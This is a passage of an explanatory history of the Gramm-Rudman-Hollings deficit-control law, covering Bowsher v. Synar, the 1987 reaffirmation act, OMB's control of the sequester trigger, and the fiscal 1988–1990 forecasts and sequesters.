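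The act's defenders replied that the Comptroller General was not really carrying out the law, because his job was mechanical. Burger disagreed, because the Comptroller General had to judge facts about the economy and the budget and interpret the act to decide which calculations it required. The President then had to follow his figures exactly. Bowsher's January report supports Burger on this point, since whether the Pentagon's $6.3 billion was open to cuts was a question of law, and the answer determined how much the Pentagon lost.

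Justices John Paul Stevens and Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but did not think the removal power made the Comptroller General subservient to Congress. They considered him an agent of Congress because most of his duties were to Congress. An agent of Congress cannot make policy for the whole country, they reasoned, because that requires a bill that passes both chambers and goes to the President.

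Justice Byron White wrote the main dissent. He accepted that the Comptroller General was carrying out the law and that Congress may not do so itself, but he thought the removal power was far too weak to amount to congressional control. Removal by joint resolution needs the President's signature or, if he vetoes it, a two-thirds vote in both chambers. White pointed out that overriding a veto is harder than impeachment and conviction, which takes a simple majority in the House and two-thirds of the Senate. Comptrollers General serve a single fifteen-year term, so they don't have to worry about reappointment. Congress had never threatened to remove any of the six who had held the office since 1921. White also thought it made good sense to have someone as nonpartisan as possible apply the budget formula, since the formula was meant to leave little room for political choice.

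Burger answered that constitutional protections cannot depend on a judge's opinion of whether an officer is on good terms with Congress. He also cited past Comptrollers General who had described themselves as part of the legislative branch. White has the stronger argument about whether the Comptroller General was independent in practice, since sixty-five years without an attempted removal is strong evidence of independence. But Burger's rule depended on who held the removal power, so it disqualified the Comptroller General even though Congress had never used that power.

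Justice Harry Blackmun, also dissenting, objected to striking down a major budget law to save an old, unused removal power. If the two were incompatible, he would have barred Congress from using the removal power, as both chambers had asked the Court to do. Burger declined, partly because the change might leave the Comptroller General answerable to the President, and partly because Congress had already specified what should happen if a court struck down the Comptroller General's role.

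### The fallback procedure

Under the backup plan, the OMB and CBO report went to a special joint committee of the members of the House and Senate budget committees. The committee had five days to turn the report into a joint resolution, which both chambers had to vote on without amendments. If the resolution passed and the President signed it, he would issue a sequester order based on it.

The formula for the cuts could stay the same, but the fallback reversed the consequence of doing nothing. Under the original procedure, the cuts took effect if Congress and the President could not agree on a budget. Under the fallback, they took effect only if the resolution passed both chambers and survived any veto. A member who wanted to protect a program had only to vote against the resolution, and anyone who voted for it would be on record as supporting across-the-board cuts. This brought back the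 situation of early 1985, in which the deficit stayed large whenever talks failed. The Congressional Research Service says that after the ruling "no automatic mechanism was in effect".

The Court gave Congress up to 60 days to use the fallback before the ruling took effect, and Congress took up the 1986 cuts first. On 17 July the House voted 339 to 72 to keep them. Voteview (1986) describes the House measure as ratifying the OMB and CBO report of 15 January, the document the fallback relied on. The final text, the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 99-366* (1986), instead ratified Reagan's February order, effective 1 March. Reagan signed it on 31 July. In his signing statement (Reagan Library, 1986), he called the cuts "an imperfect way" to reduce the deficit.

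William Gray, the Democratic chairman of the House Budget Committee, had warned that abandoning the cuts would add $15 billion to $20 billion to the deficit. That is more than the $11.7 billion the order was meant to save in its first year, but it is plausible because the order had canceled about twice that much budget authority, and some of the restored money would have been spent in later years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), a second reason for the vote was that restoring money already cut would be too disruptive.

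The lopsided vote does not prove that Congress would approve sequesters under the fallback. By July, agencies had lived with the cuts for more than four months, and only ten weeks remained in the fiscal year. Keeping the cuts was easier than undoing them, which would have meant voting for a larger deficit. To approve a new sequester, members would have had to vote for losses that had not happened yet.

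### Who could make the estimate

The sponsors needed an estimator whom both Congress and the President would accept and whose figures could legally force the President to act. After July 1986, no existing office met both conditions.

- **CBO** had the trust of Congress, but Congress appoints its director. Stevens and Blackmun both wrote that such an official could not be given this kind of power.
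- **GAO** had a long record of independence, but the Court had now ruled it out.
- **OMB** could lawfully do the job because it already worked for the President. That was also why the House did not want it to, and OMB's forecasts of the early 1980s gave the House good reason for concern.

Congress could also have given the decision to a new independent agency. Burger said the ruling cast no doubt on bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the President can remove only for specified causes. But Congress had shown no interest in creating such an agency. Stevens noted that when Congress planned for the Comptroller General losing this role, it chose to take the decision back itself instead of giving it to an independent agency.

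Repealing the 1921 removal power might have answered Burger's objection, though not Stevens's. It is less clear whether the House would still have trusted the Comptroller General. The lower court doubted it, because it thought the House saw Congress's ability to remove him as its protection. If so, the House accepted him because of the same power that made his role unlawful. But Blackmun found nothing in the 1985 debates to suggest that Congress had chosen the Comptroller General because it could control him, and he thought it had wanted someone independent of both sides.

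Congress did not settle the matter that summer. On 20 August, CBO and OMB addressed their *Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1987* (1986) to Congress instead of the Comptroller General, and any cut for the coming year would need a vote. Congress restored the automatic trigger in 1987 by giving the decision to OMB, although the House had earlier tried to prevent OMB from having it.

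## Fiscal 1987 and 1988: a near miss, then new targets

The federal deficit fell from $221.2 billion in fiscal 1986 to $149.7 billion in fiscal 1987. That was $5.7 billion above the target but below the $154 billion trigger for automatic cuts, which the law had no working way to make that year. About half of the drop came from one-time effects, and the fiscal 1988 target was $108 billion. In September 1987 Congress raised the remaining targets, postponed the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993, and gave OMB the power to trigger a sequester.

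### How the deficit came down to $150 billion

Hardly anyone had forecast a result this close to the target. In the summer of 1986 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated a fiscal 1987 deficit of $173 billion under the act's rules. CBO expected $161 billion even if Congress carried out its own budget resolution. Under the original law, an August forecast of $173 billion would have forced Congress to find $19 billion of savings or accept a sequester. After *Bowsher v. Synar*, a sequester needed a vote of both chambers, and none took place for fiscal 1987.

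The administration was no more optimistic. In January 1987, three months into the fiscal year, it predicted a deficit of $173.2 billion, which it lowered to $158.4 billion in August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Says Budget Deficit Will Dip to $158.4 Billion* (1987). The August forecast, made with six weeks of the fiscal year left, was still $8.7 billion too high.

The annual totals that Poterba and colleagues give show that most of the change was on the revenue side. The table separates out the one-time effects:

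| | Fiscal 1986 ($ billion) | Fiscal 1987 ($ billion) | Change | One-time part | Remaining change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 769.1 | 854.1 | +85.0 | +22 | +63.0 |
| Outlays | 990.3 | 1,003.8 | +13.5 | −15 | +28.5 |
| Deficit | 221.2 | 149.7 | −71.5 | −37 | −34.5 |

The extra $22 billion of revenue in fiscal 1987 came from the Tax Reform Act of 1986. The act was supposed to raise about as much as the old tax law over several years, but its provisions took effect at different times, so it raised $10 billion less than the old law would have in 1988 and $16 billion less in 1989.

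On the spending side, CBO attributes $15 billion of savings to asset sales, loan prepayments and other one-time cuts. When a borrower pays off a government loan early, the Treasury receives the cash that year but gives up later payments. Some rural electric cooperatives did this with loans from a federal bank. Before the year ended, CBO predicted that one-time factors, including payments the government had moved into neighboring years, would supply about half of the decline in the deficit.

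Without the one-time effects, the deficit would have been about $187 billion, still $34.5 billion lower than the year before. Revenue would have grown by about 8 percent and outlays by about 3 percent. This part of the improvement could continue, but only while the economy kept growing and Congress held spending growth below revenue growth.

### The step to $108 billion

The one-time effects were about to reverse. The tax reform would go from raising revenue by $22 billion to lowering it by $10 billion, a swing of $32 billion. Congress would also have to replace the $15 billion of one-time spending cuts. If nothing else had changed, the deficit would have risen by $47 billion, to about $197 billion, in a year when the target fell by $36 billion.

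President Reagan's January 1987 budget projected that the deficit would meet the fiscal 1988 target. In his budget message (Reagan Library (1987)), he said the deficit should shrink by $65 billion if Congress adopted his proposals and the economy grew as the budget assumed. That would bring it down to about $108 billion from the $173.2 billion he then expected for fiscal 1987. In February, the Congressional Budget Office's *Analysis of President's Budget* (1987) put the deficit under the same proposals at $134.4 billion, $26.4 billion over the target.

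By August even OMB forecast a fiscal 1988 deficit of $123.3 billion, more than $5 billion above the trigger, and this figure already assumed sharp spending cuts. The Los Angeles Times reported that private and congressional analysts expected deficits of $180 billion to $200 billion in 1988 and 1989. According to a second article (Los Angeles Times (1987)), they largely shared the administration's optimism about 1987 but rejected its claim that the deficit would keep falling.

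A deficit forecast of $180 billion would have been $72 billion above the old target. Judging from CBO's analysis of a $23 billion sequester for fiscal 1988, described earlier, a $72 billion sequester that spared military pay would have taken about 33 percent of the defense outlays open to uniform cuts and about 30 percent of the nondefense outlays. The prospect of cuts this deep gave both parties a reason to change the law.

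### Another debt-limit bill

Congress changed the law the same way it had passed it, through a bill to raise the debt limit. The House approved the increase automatically in June 1987, after Congress agreed on a budget resolution. In July the Senate added an amendment by Phil Gramm that rewrote much of the 1985 act. A temporary debt limit was due to expire on 23 September, and the two chambers approved the final text on the 22nd and 23rd. Reagan signed it on 29 September.

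The House had proposed raising the debt limit to $2.565 trillion, which its budget planners thought would last until the end of September 1988. The Senate had proposed $2.8 trillion until 1 May 1989, according to the bill's conference report. The negotiators kept the Senate's figure in the final bill but dropped the expiry date. This made it less likely that Congress would have to vote on the debt limit again just before the November 1988 elections.

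### The new schedule

The U.S. Congress' *Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Reaffirmation Act of 1987* (1987) replaced every target from fiscal 1988 onward. Here are the old, proposed and final targets, in billions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | 1985 law | Senate proposal, 1987 | 1987 law | Annual fall under the 1987 law | Increase over the 1985 law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
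| 1988 | 108 | 150 | 144 | 0 | 36 |
| 1989 | 72 | 130 | 136 | 8 | 64 |
| 1990 | 36 | 90 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 1991 | 0 | 45 | 64 | 36 | 64 |
| 1992 | 0 (assumed) | 0 | 28 | 36 | 28 |
| 1993 | 0 (assumed) | 0 (assumed) | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| Total | 216 | 415 | 472 | | 256 |

The 1985 targets ended with fiscal 1991, so the comparison assumes that the budget would have stayed balanced in 1992 and 1993. The old schedule then allowed $216 billion of deficits over 1988–1993, and the new one allowed $472 billion, more than twice as much. Over 1988–1991, the years both schedules covered, the total rose from $216 billion to $444 billion.

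The final schedule was looser than the one the Senate had passed, but only after 1989. Both versions allowed deficits totaling $280 billion for 1988 and 1989. For later years, the negotiators allowed $57 billion more than the Senate had and moved the deadline for a balanced budget back a year.

Congress scheduled the large reductions for after the 1988 presidential election. The old schedule would have cut the target from $144 billion to $72 billion over the two budgets due before that election, while the new one cut it by only $8 billion. The first $36 billion cut applied to fiscal 1990, so a new President would have to deal with it. House Democrats had blocked a similar delay in 1985.

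### Fixed savings for 1988 and 1989

For the first two years, Congress also limited how much a sequester could cut. As a result, the law now compared the savings Congress passed with a fixed amount.

In fiscal 1988 the required amount was $23 billion. OMB would calculate the deficit twice with the same economic assumptions, first under the laws in force on 1 January 1987 and then under the laws in force when it wrote its report. The difference was the savings achieved so far, and a sequester would supply the rest:

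**Fiscal 1988 sequester** = $23 billion − savings enacted since 1 January 1987

The sequester could not exceed $23 billion, even if new laws had increased the deficit.

Fiscal 1988 had a $10 billion margin, although the Congressional Research Service lists it as zero. The statute sets the margin at $10 billion for each year from 1988 to 1992 and at zero for 1993. The margin did not affect the size of the 1988 cut, because that year's formula included neither the margin nor the target. The required cut was $23 billion whether the forecast deficit was $150 billion or $200 billion. OMB and CBO only had to report whether the excess was larger than $10 billion.

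Fiscal 1989 had a mixed rule. If the forecast deficit was no more than $10 billion above the $136 billion target, there was no sequester. If it was higher, the cut was either the whole excess or the part of a $36 billion savings requirement that Congress had not yet met, whichever was smaller. The rule would have worked like this:

| Forecast deficit after new laws ($ billion) | Excess over target | Savings enacted since January 1988 | Required sequester |
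| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 146 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 166 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 186 | 50 | 0 | 36 |
| 186 | 50 | 20 | 16 |
| 186 | 50 | 36 | 0 |

In the last row, Congress has met the law's demands with a deficit $50 billion above the target. A budget resolution for either year could also exceed the target if it contained the required savings, and so could the President's budget for fiscal 1989. Comparing $216 billion with $472 billion therefore understates how much Congress loosened the law for these two years.

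A good argument for the change was that Congress can decide how much to cut but has much less control over interest rates, growth and tax receipts. A forecasting error also could not raise the required savings to $72 billion. But Congress could meet the requirement every year while the deficit rose, if the economy weakened or the costs of existing programs grew faster than the savings. From fiscal 1990 the limits no longer applied, and the whole excess over the target counted again.

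### OMB takes over the trigger

The 1987 act restored the automatic cut by giving the decision to OMB. CBO would publish its estimate first, on 20 August in most years. OMB would publish its own on 25 August, and the President had to issue an initial order the same day, using OMB's figures unchanged. CBO would publish a revised report on 10 October, and OMB's revised report and the President's final order would follow on 15 October.

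The Senate had wanted to keep the Comptroller General involved by having him review a joint report from OMB and CBO. OMB would then have given "due regard" to his conclusions before making the final decision. The negotiators left him only the job of checking afterward whether the reports and orders followed the law. If a court struck down the new procedure too, Congress would vote on CBO's report instead.

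OMB also no longer had to average its figures with CBO's, so any change in its own forecast counted in full. OMB had to explain where it differed from CBO and show how the cuts would change under CBO's technical assumptions, but it did not have to adopt those assumptions.

The House had distrusted OMB in 1985, and the new act put some limits on its estimates:

- OMB had to announce its assumptions in the President's midyear budget review and then use the same ones in its August report.
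- Its estimate of Medicare spending could not differ by more than 1 percent from the one in that year's budget documents, before counting new laws and regulations.
- Its overall estimate of how quickly the Pentagon would spend its money could not differ by more than half of 1 percent from the result of using the previous year's rates. The same limit applied to nondefense programs.

These rules addressed technical estimates that OMB could easily shade, but did not restrict its forecasts of growth or interest rates. The forecasts of early 1982 had shown that optimistic economic assumptions could change the estimated deficit by tens of billions of dollars, so the President's own budget office still controlled the most important part of the forecast.

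### Tighter rules for counting savings

Congress also tried to stop the one-time measures that had lowered the fiscal 1987 deficit. New asset sales and loan prepayments would no longer reduce the deficit that OMB and CBO calculated for a sequester. The act exempted sales that Congress had required before 18 September 1987 and routine sales at their 1986 level.

In early 1988 the administration estimated a fiscal 1989 deficit of $130 billion under its proposed budget, which seemed to meet the $136 billion target. CBO pointed out that this included $10 billion of asset sales that might not count as savings under the law's asset-sale rule. Without them, the estimate was $140 billion, which was above the target but still below the $146 billion trigger.

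The rule against moving payments from one year to the next was weaker. Such a move would not count as savings unless Congress stated, in the same law that made the move, that one of three exceptions applied. For example, Congress could state that the change in timing was a necessary but secondary result of a significant policy change.

For agencies whose appropriations were unfinished, the 1987 rules added an inflation allowance to the previous year's amount. This allowance, 4.2 percent for most costs in fiscal 1988, made the deficit forecast more realistic.

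But the inflation allowance also made the $23 billion and $36 billion requirements easier to meet. If a program's nonpay budget was $10 billion in fiscal 1987, its baseline for 1988 was $10.42 billion. If Congress gave it $10 billion again, that counted as $420 million of savings in budget authority. The savings were real in the sense that the program would lose purchasing power, but the government would not be spending fewer dollars.

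### The crash and the November order

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones average, an index of major American stocks, fell by more than 500 points, or about 23 percent. OMB's first report and the President's initial order for fiscal 1988 were due the next day under the new act. The crash could not change the size of the cut, because the cut depended on the fixed $23 billion and OMB had to use its August economic assumptions.

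Leaders of both parties in Congress then began negotiating with the administration. They had until 20 November, when the final order was due, but did not enact an agreement in time. The November order called for about $23 billion of cuts, the most the act allowed.

The negotiated package replaced the sequester in December. Gilmour puts its value at about $30 billion and says congressional committees wrote the legislation after the negotiators settled the main terms. The reconciliation act, which contained many of the changes, became law on 22 December. According to Budget Counsel's *Public Laws*, the act extended the telephone tax and the top estate tax rate, limited the mortgage interest deduction for large loans, and required corporations to pay their estimated taxes sooner.

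Some of the savings were again temporary. Making a corporation pay sooner brings revenue forward without necessarily increasing what it owes. The new legislation also allowed loan prepayments, which accounted for most of the one-time savings in fiscal 1988. These prepayments could not count toward the $23 billion under the new rules, which may be one reason the package was larger than the sequester it replaced.

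The episode looks like what the sponsors had promised in 1985, since both parties negotiated under the threat of a cut and the result included taxes. But it is hard to separate the law's effect from that of the crash. Gilmour says the crash spurred the negotiations. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, argued in a paper that investors were more worried about tax increases than about the deficit, and noted that the crash came a few days after the House tax committee approved a tax on the financing of corporate takeovers. That timing is weak evidence about what caused the crash, but it shows that Congress was already working on tax increases before the crash. The crash probably made a deal more urgent, while the law gave the negotiators a deadline and a minimum amount to save.

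The fiscal 1988 deficit was $155.1 billion, close to the $157 billion CBO had projected. It was $5.4 billion higher than the year before and $11.1 billion above the new, looser target. Congress had still met the law's requirement for that year, which was to save $23 billion.

### A repair and a retreat

The 1987 act was arguably a repair, because the new trigger meant that inaction would again lead to cuts. A $23 billion sequester was also small enough for the President to carry out, so negotiators had reason to take it seriously. Reagan and Congress agreed on a package of savings within three months of his signing the act. They had reached no comparable agreement earlier that year, when the target was $108 billion and there was no trigger to enforce it.

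Looking back on the law's first three years in early 1989, Miller acknowledged that Congress had raised the targets once but concluded that they had "clearly restrained spending". As evidence, he cited the small number of new spending programs and Congress's attempts to get around the limits. Those attempts do suggest that the targets had some influence, since Congress would otherwise have had less reason to sell assets or move payment dates. But they also show that some of the apparent progress came from measures that did little to reduce later deficits.

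The less favorable reading is that Congress kept the targets only until they became hard to meet. The fiscal 1988 target of $108 billion required the first of the $36 billion reductions, and Congress replaced it two days before the fiscal year began. Congress could have restored the trigger and limited the first sequester to $23 billion without changing the targets for 1990 and later, but it raised those targets by a total of $156 billion.

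Both readings are right about part of the act. The new trigger and counting rules made the law harder to evade, and the savings limits made its threat more believable, but the higher targets made the schedule a weaker promise about future deficits. A committee that had cut its programs early to prepare for the $72 billion target in fiscal 1989 would have done so for a target that no longer existed. Anyone planning for the next $36 billion reduction, due in fiscal 1990, now had good reason to think Congress might postpone it too.

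## Fiscal 1989 and 1990: compliance measured by forecast

In October 1988 OMB forecast a fiscal 1989 deficit of $145.5 billion. That was $0.5 billion below the trigger for automatic cuts, so none followed. The actual deficit was $152.0 billion. A year later OMB forecast $116.1 billion for fiscal 1990, and President George Bush ordered $16.1 billion of cuts, most of which Congress soon undid. The fiscal 1990 deficit was $220.4 billion, more than twice the $100 billion target. The law required no further cuts in either year because compliance depended on OMB's October forecast, not the actual deficit.

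### Half a billion dollars of room

For fiscal 1989 the target was $136 billion and the trigger $146 billion. The final reports of the Office of Management and Budget and its congressional counterpart, the Congressional Budget Office's *Final Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1989* (1988), each show how new laws and regulations had changed the forecast during the year. Within each column below, the assumptions about the economy stay the same:

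| Laws and regulations in force | OMB forecast ($ billion) | CBO forecast ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 January 1988 | 140.3 | 147.5 |
| 15 August 1988 | 144.0 | 153.0 |
| October 1988 | 145.5 | 151.8 |

By OMB's count, Congress and the agencies had added $5.2 billion to the deficit since January. A disaster relief act accounted for $3.9 billion. A trade law, a food aid law and the year's appropriations added $0.3 billion each.

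None of this broke a rule. The year's $36 billion savings requirement applied only if the forecast exceeded the trigger, and in January the forecast was $5.7 billion below it, so Congress could use up nearly all of that margin without owing any savings. OMB's director told Congress that it had "demonstrated fiscal restraint" in its spending bills.

CBO agreed that new laws had raised the deficit since January, by $4.4 billion, but it thought Congress had lowered it by $1.2 billion since August. The main reason was that CBO credited the defense appropriations with larger savings. Even so, its forecast was $5.8 billion above the trigger. If CBO's number had counted, the President would have had to cut outlays by $15.8 billion, taking 6.9 percent from the defense programs open to uniform cuts and 5.4 percent from the nondefense ones.

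### Why the forecasts differed

OMB's final report breaks down the gap between the two forecasts. Economic assumptions cover growth, inflation and interest rates. Technical assumptions cover such things as how quickly the Pentagon spends its money. Positive numbers in this table mean that CBO expected a larger deficit:

| Source of the difference | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Interest rates | +5.5 |
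| Other economic assumptions | −0.5 |
| **All economic assumptions** | **+5.0** |
| Defense spending | +4.7 |
| Aid to failing banks and savings and loans | +3.1 |
| Other technical assumptions | −5.8 |
| **All technical assumptions** | **+2.0** |
| Adjustments the act required only of OMB | −0.8 |
| Laws and rules adopted after CBO finished | +0.2 |
| **Total** | **+6.4** |

The interest rate assumption alone was enough to decide whether there would be a sequester. OMB assumed that three-month Treasury bills would pay an average of 5.6 percent in fiscal 1989 and ten-year Treasury notes 8.2 percent. The Congressional Budget Office's January 1990 *Economic and Budget Outlook* gives 8.1 percent for bills and 8.5 percent for notes in calendar 1989, which includes the last nine months of that fiscal year. So OMB was close on long-term rates but about 2.5 percentage points too low on short-term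 rates.

According to a CBO rule of thumb that Miller reproduces, the fiscal 1989 deficit would rise by about $3 billion if all interest rates were one percentage point higher from January 1989. By that rule, an error of about a sixth of a point in forecasting rates was enough to push OMB's deficit forecast over the trigger. An error of 2.5 points on every kind of debt would have added about $7.5 billion to the deficit. The actual increase was probably smaller because long-term rates were close to the forecast, but interest could still explain much of the $6.5 billion by which the deficit exceeded OMB's number.

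The actual deficit of $152.0 billion was almost exactly what the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had forecast under the act's rules, but this was partly luck. The rules did not let CBO count most early loan repayments as savings, and it expected $5.2 billion of them, so this forecast was higher than the deficit it expected. CBO's ordinary forecast in August 1988 was $148 billion, about $4 billion too low. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also warned that its number followed the act's rules and was not an ordinary forecast. If OMB left out a similar amount of repayments, its ordinary forecast would have been about $140 billion, and its error nearly $12 billion.

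### Was the forecast shaded?

OMB had a motive to forecast a low deficit. A forecast above the trigger would have required at least $10 billion of cuts, half of them from defense, less than four weeks before the presidential election. In August the Los Angeles Times' *Budget Office Forecasts Lower ’89 Deficit, No Automatic Cuts* reported CBO's prediction that OMB's forecast would not trigger cuts. In October the Los Angeles Times' *Analysts Cut Projection of 1989 Deficit* (1988) reported that analysts expected OMB to keep its more favorable outlook. But OMB's number was easy to predict by then, because the act required OMB to use the assumptions it had published in the summer.

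The interest rate assumption looks optimistic even without hindsight. Treasury bills paid an average of 6.7 percent in 1988, according to the figures in Miller, so OMB was expecting rates to fall by about a percentage point. CBO later told the House Budget Committee that the Federal Reserve had been keeping monetary policy tight since 1987. OMB's optimism also fits a pattern. In March 1988 CBO had estimated that the President's proposed budget would produce a fiscal 1989 deficit of $165 billion, compared with the administration's estimate of $130 billion.

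A change in OMB's assumptions during the year prevented a sequester. Under the assumptions in the President's February budget, the deficit would have been $142.7 billion with January's laws. OMB's summer update lowered that to $140.3 billion. If OMB had kept the February assumptions and added the same $5.2 billion for new laws and rules, the October forecast would have been $147.9 billion, and the President would have had to cut $11.9 billion.

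The update had a respectable reason, however. Growth in the first half of 1988 was faster than expected, and CBO also said this had improved the outlook. OMB's forecast of 3.1 percent growth for fiscal 1989 was reasonable, since the economy grew 2.9 percent in calendar 1989. CBO's forecast of 2.5 percent was too pessimistic.

The timing also weakens the case that OMB aimed for a number just under the trigger. Its August report showed $2.0 billion of room, and new laws and rules then used up about $1.5 billion of it, while the economic assumptions stayed fixed. Congress knew how much room it had, and its care to stay under the trigger may explain why the forecast ended up close to it.

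GAO found that OMB had substantially complied with the act and that its errors in a few accounts did not change the deficit forecast. But the act did not require OMB to assume a realistic interest rate. The evidence shows that OMB was optimistic about interest rates, the assumption that mattered most, and that this suited the President, but it doesn't show that anyone chose the rate to avoid a sequester. Congress also had little reason to complain, since a higher deficit forecast would have forced it to find more savings.

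### The fiscal 1990 sequester

The next target was harder to meet because it fell by $36 billion, to $100 billion. The trigger was $110 billion. In early 1989 the new Bush administration estimated that its proposals would bring the fiscal 1990 deficit down to $91 billion. CBO estimated $130 billion under the same proposals. Of the $39 billion difference, $9 billion came from economic assumptions, $8 billion from technical ones, and $22 billion from borrowing for the savings and loan rescue, which the administration had left out.

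By August OMB was forecasting a deficit of $116.2 billion under existing law. Bush signed an initial order on 25 August, and from 1 October agencies had to hold back enough money to save $16.2 billion. The administration and congressional leaders had agreed on a budget plan that would have avoided the cuts, but Congress still had to pass part of it as a reconciliation bill, which changes taxes and standing spending laws to fit a budget plan. OMB was ready to submit a different final report if the bill passed by midnight on 16 October, but Congress missed the deadline.

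The Office of Management and Budget's *Final Sequester Report, Fiscal Year 1990* (1989) put the deficit at $116.1 billion, and Bush signed the final order the same day. The cuts worked out as follows:

| | Defense | Nondefense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the required saving | $8.1 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Savings from programs with limited cuts | – | $1.8 billion |
| Left for the uniform cut | $8.1 billion | $6.2 billion |
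| Outlays open to the uniform cut | $188.0 billion | $118.8 billion |
| Uniform cut | 4.3 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Uniform cut if CBO's forecast had counted | 10.7 percent | 15.6 percent |

The defense base was much larger than the year before because Bush chose not to exempt military personnel. If he had exempted them, the cut to other defense programs would have been about 7 percent.

The last row comes from the Congressional Budget Office's *Final Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1990* (1989), which forecast a deficit of $141.3 billion and a sequester of $41.3 billion. This time the two offices' estimates differed by $25.2 billion. CBO expected slower growth, higher inflation and higher interest rates, which accounted for $13.8 billion of the difference. Technical differences accounted for another $7.1 billion.

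Most of the remaining $4.2 billion came from the 1987 rule meant to prevent low estimates. It tied OMB's estimate of how fast the Pentagon would spend to the previous year's rate. OMB expected faster spending, so it had to lower its defense estimate by $4.0 billion. Without that adjustment, OMB would have forecast a deficit of about $120 billion, and the sequester would have been a quarter larger.

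OMB's low deficit forecast weakened the act's threat of automatic cuts as well as its test of compliance, because cuts of 4 or 5 percent were much easier to accept than those CBO's forecast would have required.

### Ten weeks in force

The October order stayed in force for a little over ten weeks. In December the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1989 replaced part of the sequester with other savings. According to GAO, Congress kept 130/365 of the original cut, as though the full sequester had applied for 130 days of the year:

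**Revised sequester** = $16.1 billion × 130 ÷ 365 = $5.7 billion

*Final Order for Emergency Deficit Control Measures for Fiscal Year 1990* (Bush, 1989) put the smaller cut into effect on 27 December, taking 1.5 percent from defense programs and 1.4 percent from nondefense programs. The nondefense rate fell further than the defense rate, probably because the programs with limited cuts could supply a larger share of a small total.

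The outcome was firmer than in 1987, when Congress replaced the whole $23 billion sequester, because this time agencies permanently lost some money. But Congress gave up $10.4 billion of cuts in exchange for the new law, and some of that law's savings came from accounting changes.

### Leaving the Postal Service out

The reconciliation act moved the Postal Service off budget, so its income and spending no longer counted in the budget totals. The change applied from fiscal 1990, which was already under way. Budget Counsel reproduces the provision in *Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1989 Taking the Postal Service Off Budget*.

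Mitchell (1990), in *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester*, a Heritage Foundation paper that defended the deficit targets, lists the change among the year's budget gimmicks. He gives these amounts:

- Congress claimed $1.7 billion of savings from moving the Postal Service off budget, although the Treasury still had to borrow as much as before.
- Congress then required the Postal Service to make a one-time payment of $400 million to a part of the government that was still on budget. A payment from one part of the government to another doesn't change what the government has to borrow. But the budget now counted the money coming in and ignored the money going out, so the deficit appeared to fall by $400 million.
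- Moving the Farm Credit system, which lends to farmers, off budget produced another $400 million of savings on paper.

Together these changes total $2.5 billion, about a quarter of the sequester that Congress canceled. Mitchell supported the law and wanted to keep the automatic cuts, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its loopholes.

Social Security was also off budget by this time, but the act still counted it toward the targets. Its surplus was $57 billion in fiscal 1990, according to Poterba and colleagues, and without it the year's deficit would have been $277 billion. There is a good case for counting Social Security, since its surplus reduces what the Treasury has to borrow from the public. The same reasoning would have kept the Postal Service in, but Congress left it out even though it added to the deficit.

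The 1987 rules also did not cover some changes in the timing of payments. Because 1 October 1989 was a Sunday, the military payday moved to Friday, 29 September, the last working day of fiscal 1989. The government also paid some farm subsidies early. Both changes raised the fiscal 1989 deficit, long after that year's test, and lowered the deficit forecast for fiscal 1990. CBO explained that the ban on counting such shifts did not apply because no new law or regulation had caused them.

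### Borrowing for the savings and loan rescue

The largest accounting question that year concerned savings and loan associations, lenders that took deposits and mostly made home loans. Many had failed, and the federal government had insured their depositors. In early 1989 the administration proposed a new corporation that would borrow in private credit markets to help pay for the rescue. Its borrowing would not count toward the deficit.

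CBO's analysis of the proposal puts such borrowing at $10 billion in fiscal 1989, $25 billion in 1990 and $15 billion in 1991. The choice of accounting determined whether the government appeared to meet the fiscal 1990 target. CBO estimated a deficit of $130 billion under the administration's policies when it counted the borrowing. Leaving out both the borrowing and asset sales lowered the estimate to $109 billion, $1 billion below the trigger.

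OMB estimated that the rescue law Congress passed in August 1989 would reduce the fiscal 1990 deficit by $12.8 billion, by far the largest change from any law that year. The reduction probably came from the outside borrowing, which would pay for losses that the budget would otherwise have had to cover. Without the reduction, OMB would have forecast a deficit of $128.9 billion, and the sequester would have been $28.9 billion instead of $16.1 billion.

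CBO estimated that laws and regulations adopted between January and mid-August had raised the fiscal 1990 deficit by $5.5 billion, while OMB estimated that they had lowered it by $10.9 billion. In October CBO still expected $11.5 billion more spending on the savings and loan rescue than OMB did.

One could argue that the rescue should not have counted toward the target. The savings and loans had already lost the money, and cutting other programs would not bring it back. Congress could have openly exempted these costs and published the total. Instead, borrowing through a separate corporation made the official deficit look smaller without reducing the cost of the rescue.

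The baseline rules could have hidden even more of the deficit. CBO warned in October 1989 that food stamps were due to expire at the start of fiscal 1991 and that the rules did not let forecasters assume Congress would renew them. Nobody expected the program to end, but leaving it out would sharply reduce the forecast deficit and make a sequester unlikely.

### A $220 billion deficit with no further cut

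The two offices' October 1989 forecasts for fiscal 1990 were both far from the result:

| | OMB forecast ($ billion) | CBO forecast ($ billion) | Actual ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 1,074.8 | 1,071.4 | 1,031.5 |
| Outlays | 1,190.9 | 1,212.8 | 1,251.9 |
| Deficit | 116.1 | 141.3 | 220.4 |

OMB's deficit forecast was $104.3 billion too low, because revenue was $43.3 billion lower than forecast and outlays were $61.0 billion higher. Poterba and colleagues attribute part of the rise in outlays as a share of the economy to economic weakness in 1990. The savings and loan rescue was also expensive, and in late 1990 CBO expected it to keep deficits at record levels for two more years.

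Optimism at OMB explains only part of this error, because CBO's forecast was also $79.1 billion too low. If CBO's forecast had determined the sequester, the cut would have been $41.3 billion. Even if all of that had been added to everything else Congress did, the deficit would still have been about $179 billion. An independent forecaster would have made the 1990 test stricter but could not have brought the deficit close to $100 billion.

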